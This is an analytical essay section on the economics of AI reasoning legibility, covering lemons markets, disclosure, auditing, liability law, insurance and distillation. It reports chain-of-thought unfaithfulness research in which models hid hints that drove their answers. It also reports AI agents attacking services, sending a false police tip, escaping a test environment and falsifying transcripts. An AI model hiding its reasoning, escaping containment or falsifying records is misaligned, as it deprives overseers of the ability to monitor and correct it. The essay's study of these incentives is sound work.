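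*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out what drove their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a customer who mistook length for thoroughness would have preferred the misleading text. These rates may not apply to current models doing harder work, because both models are now old and a model has little need to write everything down when answering a multiple-choice question.

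A large customer could run this test itself. To estimate the omission rate to within five percentage points, it would need about

1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384

cases in which the hint changed the answer. If one hint in ten does so, the customer has to ask 3,840 questions twice each. At an invented price of 5 cents a run, that costs $384. The obstacle is access, because the test needs the raw reasoning and some developers supply only a summary. The result also covers just one kind of omission in one version of the model, so the customer would have to repeat the test after every update.

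### Paying for the average

George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a good product can disappear from the market when only the seller knows its quality. His main example was used cars, but the argument also works for AI systems if some have honest reasoning, others have reasoning that only looks honest, and buyers can't tell which is which.

| System | Worth to the buyer | Cost to the seller |
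|---|---|---|
| Honest reasoning | $100 | $80 |
| Lookalike | $50 | $40 |

A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $75. The honest seller loses $5 on every sale and leaves. Buyers then realise that only lookalikes remain and pay no more than $50. They would gladly have paid $50 extra for honest reasoning that cost only $40 extra to supply, so the market loses $10 of value on each sale. If s is the honest share of the market, the honest seller stays only when

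100s + 50(1 − s) ≥ 80

which means at least 60% of the systems must be honest.

An AI developer in this position could stay in the market with the same product and stop spending money on legibility. For example, it could skip a final stage of training that keeps the model's reasoning informative, and its customers might never notice.

Reputation can prevent this when customers learn from experience. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Of Claude's users, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who knew of it but didn't use it. Users may have come to trust Claude through experience, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to choose it. Either way, people who use an assistant learn mostly whether its answers are good, and much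 less about whether its reasoning is true.

### When silence gives a seller away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached a much more hopeful result in separate papers in 1981. Suppose five honest developers have tested how often their models' reasoning mentions what drove the answer, and the scores are 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 60. The developers with 100 and 80 gain by publishing, which lowers the average of the rest to 40. The developer with 60 then gains by publishing, and after that the one with 40. Only the worst developer stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that it scored lowest, so all the information comes out without a mandate.

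Voluntary disclosure of legibility works only if sellers know how legible their own designs are, can prove it and can publish the result cheaply. Buyers must also care about the legibility score, notice when one is missing and assume the worst.

AI developers roughly know how legible their models are. OpenAI measured the fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability well enough to announce it, although any such test covers only some kinds of behaviour. Proving legibility to outsiders is harder, because they mostly have to take the developer's word for a score. Developers also use different tests, so one company's 80 might be another's 60. The common indicators that Davies and Bearman propose would make scores easier to compare. Publishing scores is easy, but publishing enough raw reasoning for others to check them also gives rivals material to copy.

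Consumers often don't notice what sellers leave out. In Zou's survey, more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, yet roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on those conversations. People who don't know such a policy are unlikely to infer anything from a missing monitorability score. Corporate buyers should do better, because they can ask for the score and treat a refusal as a bad sign.

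Evidence from salad dressing partly supports the theory. Alan Mathios found in a 2000 study that low-fat dressings generally carried nutrition labels before the United States required them, while most high-fat dressings didn't. The fattiest dressings lost sales once labels became compulsory. Some shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about a missing label, even though fat is far easier to measure than the honesty of an AI's reasoning.

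AI developers may even be safer not disclosing how hard their models are to monitor. OpenAI drew criticism for announcing that Astra was harder to monitor, while a developer that never published a comparable figure would have given critics less to quote.

### Certificates, and who pays for them

An independent certifier could solve the buyer's problem by testing the system and publishing the result. People seem willing to pay for such reassurance. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to what the protection was worth in theory, and people who chose to use the personalised AI bid more than that. But the label was a perfect guarantee, and the paper acknowledges that many real labels are not.

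Sellers usually pay certifiers, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. The economist Benjamin Edelman studied TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, and found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards weren't strict enough to keep them out.

Changing who pays auditors can help a great deal. Factories in Gujarat, India, had to have their pollution audited, but they chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to a random group of plants, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less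 likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. The state regulator backed the experiment, but a group of large AI customers could set up a similar fund themselves.

Existing AI certificates mostly don't test legibility. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that Anthropic and others hold certificates for, covers how a company manages its AI. A company can meet it with a model whose stated reasoning regularly leaves out what drove the answer.

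### Two firms deciding how much to explain

Suppose buyers could recognise a good explanation. Competition still might not produce complete ones, according to a model of two rival firms by Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*. The firms sell a product that relies on AI decisions, such as loans. They decide whether to explain those decisions, then choose their quality, then set their prices. A customer's benefit from firm i is

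uᵢ = V + θqᵢ − pᵢ − t(1 − ξᵢ)|x − eᵢ|

Here V is what the basic product is worth, q is quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The explanation level ξ runs from 0 to 1. If a loan decision depends on eight facts about the applicant and the firm explains six of them, ξ is 0.75. The last term is the customer's loss from a poorly fitting explanation. In that term, x is the kind of explanation that would suit the customer, e is the kind the firm offers, and t is how much the mismatch matters. Each firm also pays βq² for its quality.

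In this model, who gains from explanations depends on whether customers differ mainly over quality or over explanations. If they differ mainly over quality, both firms are willing to offer explanations, and customers get the whole benefit because prices and profits stay the same. If they differ mainly over explanations, and the firms explain in different ways, only the higher-quality firm gains by offering them. It gains only at a high level of explanation, and its rival's profit falls. A lower-quality firm never gains by being the only one to explain, so it can't make up for a weak product by explaining it well.

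Compulsory full explanation causes trouble when explanations are the main thing that distinguishes the firms. If a mandate makes both explain to the same level, they choose equal quality and the price settles at

p = t(1 − ξ)

Suppose t is $100 and β is 0.01, which are invented figures. Each firm then spends $0.69 on quality for every customer in the market, and the firms split the customers equally.

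| Required explanation level | Price | Each firm's profit per customer in the market |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 | $24.31 |
| 90% | $10 | $4.31 |
| 100% | $0 | −$0.69 |

Customers benefit as the required level rises, because they get better explanations and lower prices. At 100%, though, the products are identical and a price war drives the price to zero. Neither firm can recover what it spent on quality, so both leave the market and customers have nothing to buy.

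In the model, requiring some explanation usually makes society better off, although it adds nothing when customers care little about explanations. Without a mandate, two firms that explain in different ways both choose a level of 1 − 1/(36βt), about 97% with these figures. They hold back the last 3% to keep their products different, even though explaining costs them nothing. According to Davis, in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, the researchers also emphasised, when the journal *Marketing Science* accepted their work, that partial explanation can encourage firms to offer better products.

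Real AI companies also differ in brand, speed and what their models are good at, so full explanation would be unlikely to make their products identical. The economic model also assumes that explaining doesn't reduce accuracy or reveal secrets, and that the explanations are true. If customers can't check an explanation, a firm can make up a more pleasing one instead of holding back 3% of the real one. The result is a good argument against requiring a complete explanation of every decision, but it has little bearing on whether to require that an AI model's written reasoning be honest.

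### What people say they would pay

The early evidence on demand was discouraging. König, Wurster and Siewert (2021), in a draft of *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable...*, asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between imaginary personal assistants with different features and costs. Participants valued explanations, but minor costs cancelled out that value. The draft concluded that consumer demand would hardly bring about explainable, sustainable AI, and that regulation was needed. The published version (2022) concluded more mildly that the results matter for policy. Both versions predate ChatGPT, so participants were judging much simpler assistants.

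Later experiments also found a modest preference for transparency. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 829 people in four countries chose between AI systems for medicine, lending or education. Transparency ranked third of 11 ethical principles, behind privacy and fairness. The study estimated that about 54% of people would choose a system offering transparency over an otherwise equal one offering solidarity, the least valued principle. The largest group of participants, 47%, had no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. The systems had no prices, so the study can't show what anyone would pay.

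People appear more willing to give up accuracy than money for transparency, at least in hypothetical choices. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), Hunsicker, König and Langer offered 468 people three systems: one that was 75% accurate and fully transparent, one that was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and one that was 95% accurate and opaque. The average choice was almost exactly the middle option. Participants favoured accuracy more in medicine than in hiring, lending or criminal justice. They were imagining themselves as the organisation buying the system, and nobody was affected by the extra mistakes.

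Explanations can also raise what people offer for a product. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants received free financial advice from an algorithm for several days and then decided what to pay for it. Those who had seen short, simple explanations offered more, which the researchers linked to greater trust. This is encouraging for sellers of legible systems, but a simple, persuasive explanation may raise the price whether or not it is true, so sellers of systems that only appear legible could benefit too.

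Demand for explanations is stronger among people who have received an unfavourable decision. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) studied counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a decision, such as a higher income on a loan application. Users didn't much like these explanations unless the decision had gone against them. Rejected job applicants in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) strongly wanted explanations, but only 25% would have paid more than 20 Australian dollars for an ideal one.

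A rejected applicant isn't the software company's customer, though. The employer buys the system, and it may prefer not to give reasons that an applicant could dispute. Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, suggest that explanations for consumers are rare because nobody has found a good way to make money from them. They propose selling advertisements alongside the explanations. An applicant might read that knowing the programming language Python would have secured an interview, and see an advertisement for a Python course beside it. They recognise that this could corrupt the explanation. If several changes would each have led to an interview, the company earns most by mentioning the one that advertisers will pay for.

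### What people do when it costs them something

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested demand for explanations with real money. Participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a $10,000 loan. An AI system had rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation.

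Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the ratings and more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they knew the explanations might involve race or gender. The difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones. Some people seem not to have wanted to learn that a profitable decision was also discriminatory. A bank with similar incentives might pay for accurate predictions and be happy not to know how the system makes them.

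Chan also found that people undervalue explanations that would help them. In another experiment, an AI system rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason, the rating was probably wrong. Instead, offers fell by 25.6%. They rose only after the researchers had guided participants through the reasoning, this time by 23.7%. Willingness to pay may therefore understate how much legibility would benefit a buyer. But sellers respond to what buyers offer, so undervaluing explanations still reduces B.

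Zou found a similar gap between what consumers say and what they do. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, far fewer than said they were concerned. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher, but only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Familiarity, price and features evidently matter more to most people than the trust they report.

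Zou's own choice experiment suggests a drawback of legibility, although it didn't include explanations. Users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep the conversations out of training. A record that the developer's staff can easily read may therefore deter some consumers, unless the developer can promise that only software will read it.

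### What companies buy

Companies have more reason to want legible systems, because they have to repair and defend what they deploy. In a 2024 McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents called explainability a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17% said their organisations were working to reduce that risk.

Two investment firms surveyed AI buyers in 2025, and neither listed legibility among the main reasons for choosing a model. Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical leaders in the middle of the year and found that 11% had switched AI suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. It concluded that performance drove these decisions more than price did. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers and reported that security and cost were gaining on accuracy and reliability as reasons for choosing a model. Both firms invest in AI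 companies, and Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so their market figures deserve some caution, but neither has an obvious reason to play down legibility.

Prices provide some evidence that doesn't depend on surveys. OpenAI has charged business customers the same rate for reasoning tokens they aren't allowed to read as for visible text, and customers have kept buying these models. They might still prefer to read the reasoning, but that preference hasn't been strong enough to force OpenAI to show it.

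### Contracts and government buyers

A buyer that can't verify legibility can still require the seller to pay when its claims prove wrong. In a hypothetical contract, a developer charges an extra $20,000 a year for honest reasoning. An auditor checks 50 records a year, and the developer promises to refund $1,000 for each one that the auditor shows to be missing a decisive reason.

| Seller | Records that omit a decisive reason | Yearly refunds | Left from the $20,000 |
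|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5% | $2,500 | $17,500 |
| Lookalike | 75% | $37,500 | −$17,500 |

A developer whose AI only looks legible would lose money on a warranty of legibility, so buyers can learn something from a developer's willingness to offer one. Grossman's 1981 paper analysed warranties for this reason. The contract also has to give the auditor access to the raw reasoning, require notice before the model changes, and specify how to prove that an omission mattered. A large bank might be able to negotiate such terms, but a small firm that accepts a developer's standard contract online can't.

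Governments are large enough to demand similar terms, but so far they have mostly asked for documents. A July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" set conditions for the language models that US federal agencies buy. It allowed suppliers to show compliance through their system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and required agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practical. Under guidance issued that December, agencies should obtain at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report problems. A supplier could provide all of these even if nobody can follow its model's reasoning.

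The European Commission's model contract clauses for public buyers go further. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to help the public body explain how the system reached a particular decision. The clauses are voluntary, and an after-the-fact explanation may be enough to satisfy them. They could still make explanations more widely available, much as the Pentagon's purchasing condition did for COBOL compilers. But that condition didn't make programmers write readable COBOL, and requiring only an explanation doesn't ensure that it is true.

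### Interpretability as a selling point

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected that customers would in future reward companies that could explain their models. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that place a high value on being able to explain decisions. He warned competitors to invest more if they didn't want this to happen. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he said Anthropic's early investment in interpretability "had no commercial value".

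Amodei's best example is mortgages, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Lenders can't legally use a system that fails this requirement, however accurate it is, so they have a strong reason to pay for one that passes. But because this demand comes from a lending rule, the example shows only that a mandate on customers can create a market for legible AI. It doesn't show that the market would exist without one. Amodei opposed requiring developers to inspect their models' internals at that stage, because it wasn't clear what such a law should specify.

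Interpretability tools also have to compete with simpler products in lending. Rudin's work suggests that a readable model can often match an opaque one on the tabular data lenders use, so a bank that needs explanations could buy a readable model instead of a language model with an interpretability tool attached. The tool is more likely to sell for work that only a language model can do, such as reviewing a long contract. But it is less clear that the tool can give a reason the customer could rely on in such work, since descriptions from Anthropic's autoencoders sometimes include invented details.

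By late 2026, the clearest commercial benefits of interpretability at Anthropic came from auditing and monitoring its own models. Better audits may help sell the models by making them more reliable, but then customers are paying for reliability, which they can judge from experience. A developer could test Amodei's claim by offering the same model with and without explanations checked by an independent auditor, charging more for the version with explanations, and seeing how many customers outside regulated industries chose it.

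## How liability and insurance reward or punish legibility

Few customers have paid extra for a system they can read, but developers may still want one in case someone sues them. A readable record of what the system was doing can raise or lower how much they have to pay.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a care company uses an AI system to schedule medicines, and a patient ends up in hospital after a double dose. To win compensation from the developer, the patient usually has to prove that they were harmed and that the cause was either the developer's failure to take reasonable care (negligence) or a defect in the product (strict product liability). Under strict product liability, the developer can be liable for a defect however careful it was.

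When a patient sues an AI developer over a medication error, hospital records prove the harm, but most of the other evidence is on the developer's computers. If the system reasoned in text, the log may show that it misread "every 12 hours" as "every 6 hours", which gives the patient a strong case, or that a nurse entered the wrong prescription, which gives the developer a defence. Without readable reasoning, each side pays experts to rerun the system and argue about the results. If the experts can't settle the matter, the side with the burden of proof loses. That is normally the patient, so unreadable reasoning tends to protect the developer.

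### Toyota's engine software

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when the car wouldn't slow down. The crash seriously injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota's lawyers argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, while the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota* blamed the throttle-control software.

NASA had already studied Toyota's throttle system for the US government, and reported in 2011 that it had found no electronic cause of unintended acceleration but couldn't rule one out. The claimants' software expert, Michael Barr, then spent more than a year studying the source code in a secure room. Barr and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, testified that the code was badly tangled. It had about 10,000 global variables, which are values that many parts of a program can change. The function that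 calculated the throttle angle scored 146 for cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of independent routes through the code. Koopman treated anything above 50 as untestable.

Barr also identified a way for the car to accelerate by itself. A single corrupted bit in memory could stop one of the program's tasks and leave the throttle open, and the fail-safes might not detect the fault. In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had shown reckless disregard for safety. The two sides settled before the jury could set punitive damages, and Toyota soon began settling hundreds of similar cases.

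Nobody proved that a bit had flipped in Bookout's car. Barr said such a failure would leave no trace, and the jury only had to find that a software defect was more likely than not. The trial also didn't establish that hard-to-read code is a legal defect in itself, since the experts also criticised missing safety protections. Because the case settled, no appeal court reviewed the verdict.

The tangled code hurt Toyota because the company had trouble showing that the code was safe. But the experts could still read it and compare it with accepted programming standards, which they couldn't have done with a neural network's weights. The case is therefore better evidence that messy code hurts a defendant in court than that an opaque design would.

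### When a record helps the firm and when it hurts

Toyota paid far more over a separate problem with floor mats and sticking pedals, agreeing in 2014 to a $1.2 billion penalty for misleading the public about them. According to the US Justice Department, Toyota had cancelled a change to the pedal's design and told staff not to put the cancellation in writing. Someone at Toyota evidently recognized that a written record could be used against the company.

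A firm's expected yearly bill is the number of incidents, times the share of claims it loses, times the average payment. These figures are invented:

| Design and conduct | Serious incidents | Claims lost | Average payment | Expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 10 | 30% | $1 million | $3 million |
| Legible, and the firm fixes what it finds | 5 | 40% | $1 million | $2 million |
| Legible, and the firm ignores warnings | 10 | 80% | $3 million | $24 million |

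The careful firm catches half its faults before they hurt anyone. Some of its records clear it and others help claimants, so it loses a slightly larger share of claims than the opaque firm. If that share rose above 60%, it would pay more than the opaque firm despite having half as many accidents. The careless firm pays most because its records show it knew about the danger, for which American courts can add punitive damages.

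A firm can protect itself from liability by acting on warnings or by keeping fewer records. Courts may penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but generally not for never creating it. New AI laws only partly address this problem. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents without specifying what evidence they must keep.

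### Finding misconduct before the auditor does

Regulators' audits can create the same dilemma. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model a firm whose algorithm may break the rules without the firm knowing. The firm chooses how explainable to make the algorithm (x) and how hard to look for misconduct. It wants to minimise

C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

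Here C(x) is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would naturally be, and p is the probability that the algorithm behaves properly. Ψ is the cost of achieving p. This cost falls as explainability rises because the firm can find faults more easily. In the last term, which is the expected fine, m is the chance of an audit, η is the chance that an audit catches any misconduct, and F is the fine.

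Suppose the fine is $10 million and the regulator audits half the time. Preventing misconduct costs 5p² million dollars with an opaque algorithm and half as much with a legible one. Leaving out C(x), the firm's best choices are:

| Chance that an audit catches misconduct | Design | Chance of misconduct | Prevention | Expected fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Opaque | 70% | $0.45 million | $2.10 million | $2.55 million |
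| 60% | Legible | 40% | $0.90 million | $1.20 million | $2.10 million |
| 20% | Opaque | 90% | $0.05 million | $0.90 million | $0.95 million |
| 80% | Legible | 20% | $1.60 million | $0.80 million | $2.40 million |

When the auditor does equally well with either design, the firm would pay up to $450,000 for legibility. When legibility mainly helps the auditor, the firm loses $1.45 million by choosing it, even though misconduct becomes much rarer. It may even pay to make the algorithm more obscure. (The table holds the audit rate fixed, whereas the regulator in the full model adjusts it.)

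Making firms disclose how explainable their algorithms are can help or backfire. The regulator may audit explainable firms less, trusting that they have checked their own algorithms, or audit them more because it is more likely to catch something. If the second effect is stronger, Lambin and Raizonville suggest a minimum standard of explainability or no audits. Their result is purely theoretical and assumes that the regulator must prove misconduct. They expect that firms would have a much stronger incentive to be explainable if they had to prove their innocence.

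### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has moved partway towards this in private lawsuits. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). It explicitly makes software a product, which brings commercial AI systems under strict liability. The Council of the European Union (2024) explained that people were struggling to gather evidence as products, including AI, became more complex.

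A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But anyone with a plausible claim can now ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the developer may have to organise the material into a comprehensible presentation instead of just handing over documents. A developer with a readable log would find that easier than one with only activations.

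If the developer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* calls this a powerful incentive to cooperate. However, the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and if a model doesn't write out its reasoning, the developer has no reasoning text to disclose.

Another presumption partly closes this gap. If the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" because the product is so complex, and shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link. The developer then needs evidence to rebut the presumption. Suppose this makes the opaque firm in the earlier example lose 70% of the claims against it instead of 30%, and doesn't affect the careful legible firm. The opaque firm's bill rises to $7 million, and a legible design now saves $5 million instead of $1 million.

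One defence could still reward opacity. A developer avoids liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, so it might argue that nobody could have found a defect hidden in billions of weights. But the defence fails if science could have discovered the defect by any method, and ordinary testing finds many defects without explaining them. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany will mostly keep it.

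The directive also covers only harm to individuals through death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), or damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this excludes money an AI agent loses, and that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its agent causes.

Countries have been slow to adopt the directive. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Claimants generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in countries that are late, they will depend on how broadly judges can interpret existing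 law. Even where the new rules are in force, they cover only new products, and it may be years before judgments show how much the rules reward legibility.

### Who is to blame for what an agent does?

Product liability law developed around products like kettles and cars, which don't make plans as AI agents do. Winter and O'Keefe, who say AI "turned guilty" in the summer of 2026, argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, they cite OpenAI agents that attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic agents that sent a false tip to a real police department, and a Google model that broke out of an outside tester's environment and hacked several companies.

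A person's liability for sending police a false tip usually depends on whether they knew it was false. If an AI agent sends one, it can't go to prison, but its reasoning still matters for deciding who was at fault. The agent might have misread a document, which would suggest an ordinary error. It might have lied deliberately to finish a task, which would suggest a problem with training, or believed that the police department was part of a test, which would suggest that the test was badly isolated. Without readable reasoning, these explanations may be hard to tell apart.

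Developers can be held accountable without anyone knowing what their agents were thinking. Under strict liability, the owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for a bite whatever the animal intended. If developers paid for all the harm their agents caused, victims would be compensated, and developers would have a reason to keep agents legible whenever that prevented enough harm to justify the expense. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. But strict liability works only if someone can trace the harm to the right agent and the developer has enough money to pay for it.

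A court might also blame a developer for making its agent unreadable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole industry could be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A claimant could argue that a careful developer would have kept its agent's reasoning readable, and point to an older model whose reasoning was readable. The claimant would still have to show that somebody would have read the reasoning in time to prevent the harm.

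### What insurers will cover

Many companies insure themselves against lawsuits, so insurers could encourage legibility by charging less for systems they understand. In 2025, their most visible response was to limit coverage. The *Financial Times* reported in November that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available in January 2026.

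Opacity was one of the reasons. An underwriter at the insurer Mosaic told the newspaper that the outputs of large language models were "too much of a black box". An executive at the insurance broker Aon was more worried that one faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $50,000. It expects to pay $5 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than about $6.5 million. If every business uses the same model and a single fault would hit them all, the insurer still pays $5 million a year on average, but it has a 1% chance of paying $500 million in any given year. Readable reasoning may help engineers find the shared fault early, but it doesn't make the losses independent.

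Some companies now offer AI insurance tied to assessments or audits. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters, that pay out when an AI system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and offers insurance together with audits against that standard. In early 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents based on AIUC-1 certification.

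These policies give companies a financial reason to test their systems and keep logs. But an insurer mainly needs to predict how often a system will fail and how much the failures will cost, which it can estimate from tests and past claims. A company may therefore get cover for an opaque agent if the agent performs reliably and is strictly limited in what it can do. Insurance is more likely to reward legibility for systems that change too quickly to build up a claims history, or whose rare failures would be too expensive to learn from.

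### Harm beyond the reach of a lawsuit

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million. It would turn down a legible design that cost $200 million a year and prevented the disaster, even though the design would save society five times its cost. Insurance covers little of the harm the developer can't pay for. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, and one of its sources put the amount well below that.

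In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in which courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Developers would then pay for the risk of a disaster before it happened. Readable reasoning would help courts recognise such cases, because an agent may have planned something far more dangerous than what it managed to do. But developers would also have another reason not to keep records of that reasoning, since the records could expose them to punitive damages.

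The cause of a harm can be hard to trace even with good records. One company may train a model, another may adapt it, and a third may connect it to customers' accounts, so each will have logs of only part of what happened. Agents can also falsify their own transcripts, as some did in the Hugging Face attack.

Other harms are too small or too widely spread for anyone to sue over. If an assistant's poor advice costs 10 million people $2 each, the total damage is $20 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $2. The EU directive lets representatives sue on behalf of groups, but only for the kinds of damage it covers, so it doesn't help a job applicant rejected by a biased system. In 2022 the European Commission proposed rules that would have made it easier for such people to get evidence, but it withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026 socialist and green members of the European Parliament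 called for new AI liability rules, while their centre-right allies argued that Europe already had enough regulation.

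## Why AI developers hide how their systems work

A developer's records can be used against it in court, but competitors can benefit from them much sooner. A visible chain of thought is good training material for a rival model, so a developer that shows it gives competitors some of the benefit of what it spent teaching its model to reason. This loss is the strongest commercial reason for secrecy, and it is the second part of C, alongside lost performance.

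### How one model learns from another

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company might start with 100,000 programming problems. It sends each one to the teacher, saves the replies, throws out those that fail a test, and trains the student to reproduce the rest. In the usual method, training minimises

L = −Σ log P(token | problem, earlier tokens)

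Here P is the probability the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. The lower P is, the more training adjusts the student's weights.

If the teacher returns only the answer "42", the sum has one or two terms and the student learns nothing about the method. A chain of thought might add 5,000 terms, including those where the teacher checked its work or abandoned a bad approach.

A small number of reasoning traces from one model can substantially improve another. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 problems, with reasoning written by a Google model. Its score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 27% to 50%. The same year, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, compared distillation with reinforcement learning on an open model of the same size. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 47% on that exam, while distillation,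 using about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's larger R1 model, brought it to 73%.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which student models learned coding and defensive security work from either exact reasoning traces or high-level summaries. Those trained on exact traces did better, even after some further training.

Others can still use a model to train their own when its chain of thought is hidden. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists four ways to train a student model using a stronger one. One is extracting the stronger model's chain of thought. The other three, which don't require it, are generating training data, cleaning data and grading the student model's work.

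### The accusations of 2026

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

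The alleged scale of distillation then grew. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June about 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs and attributed 151 million exchanges aimed at Claude's chain of thought to a single Alibaba operation (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

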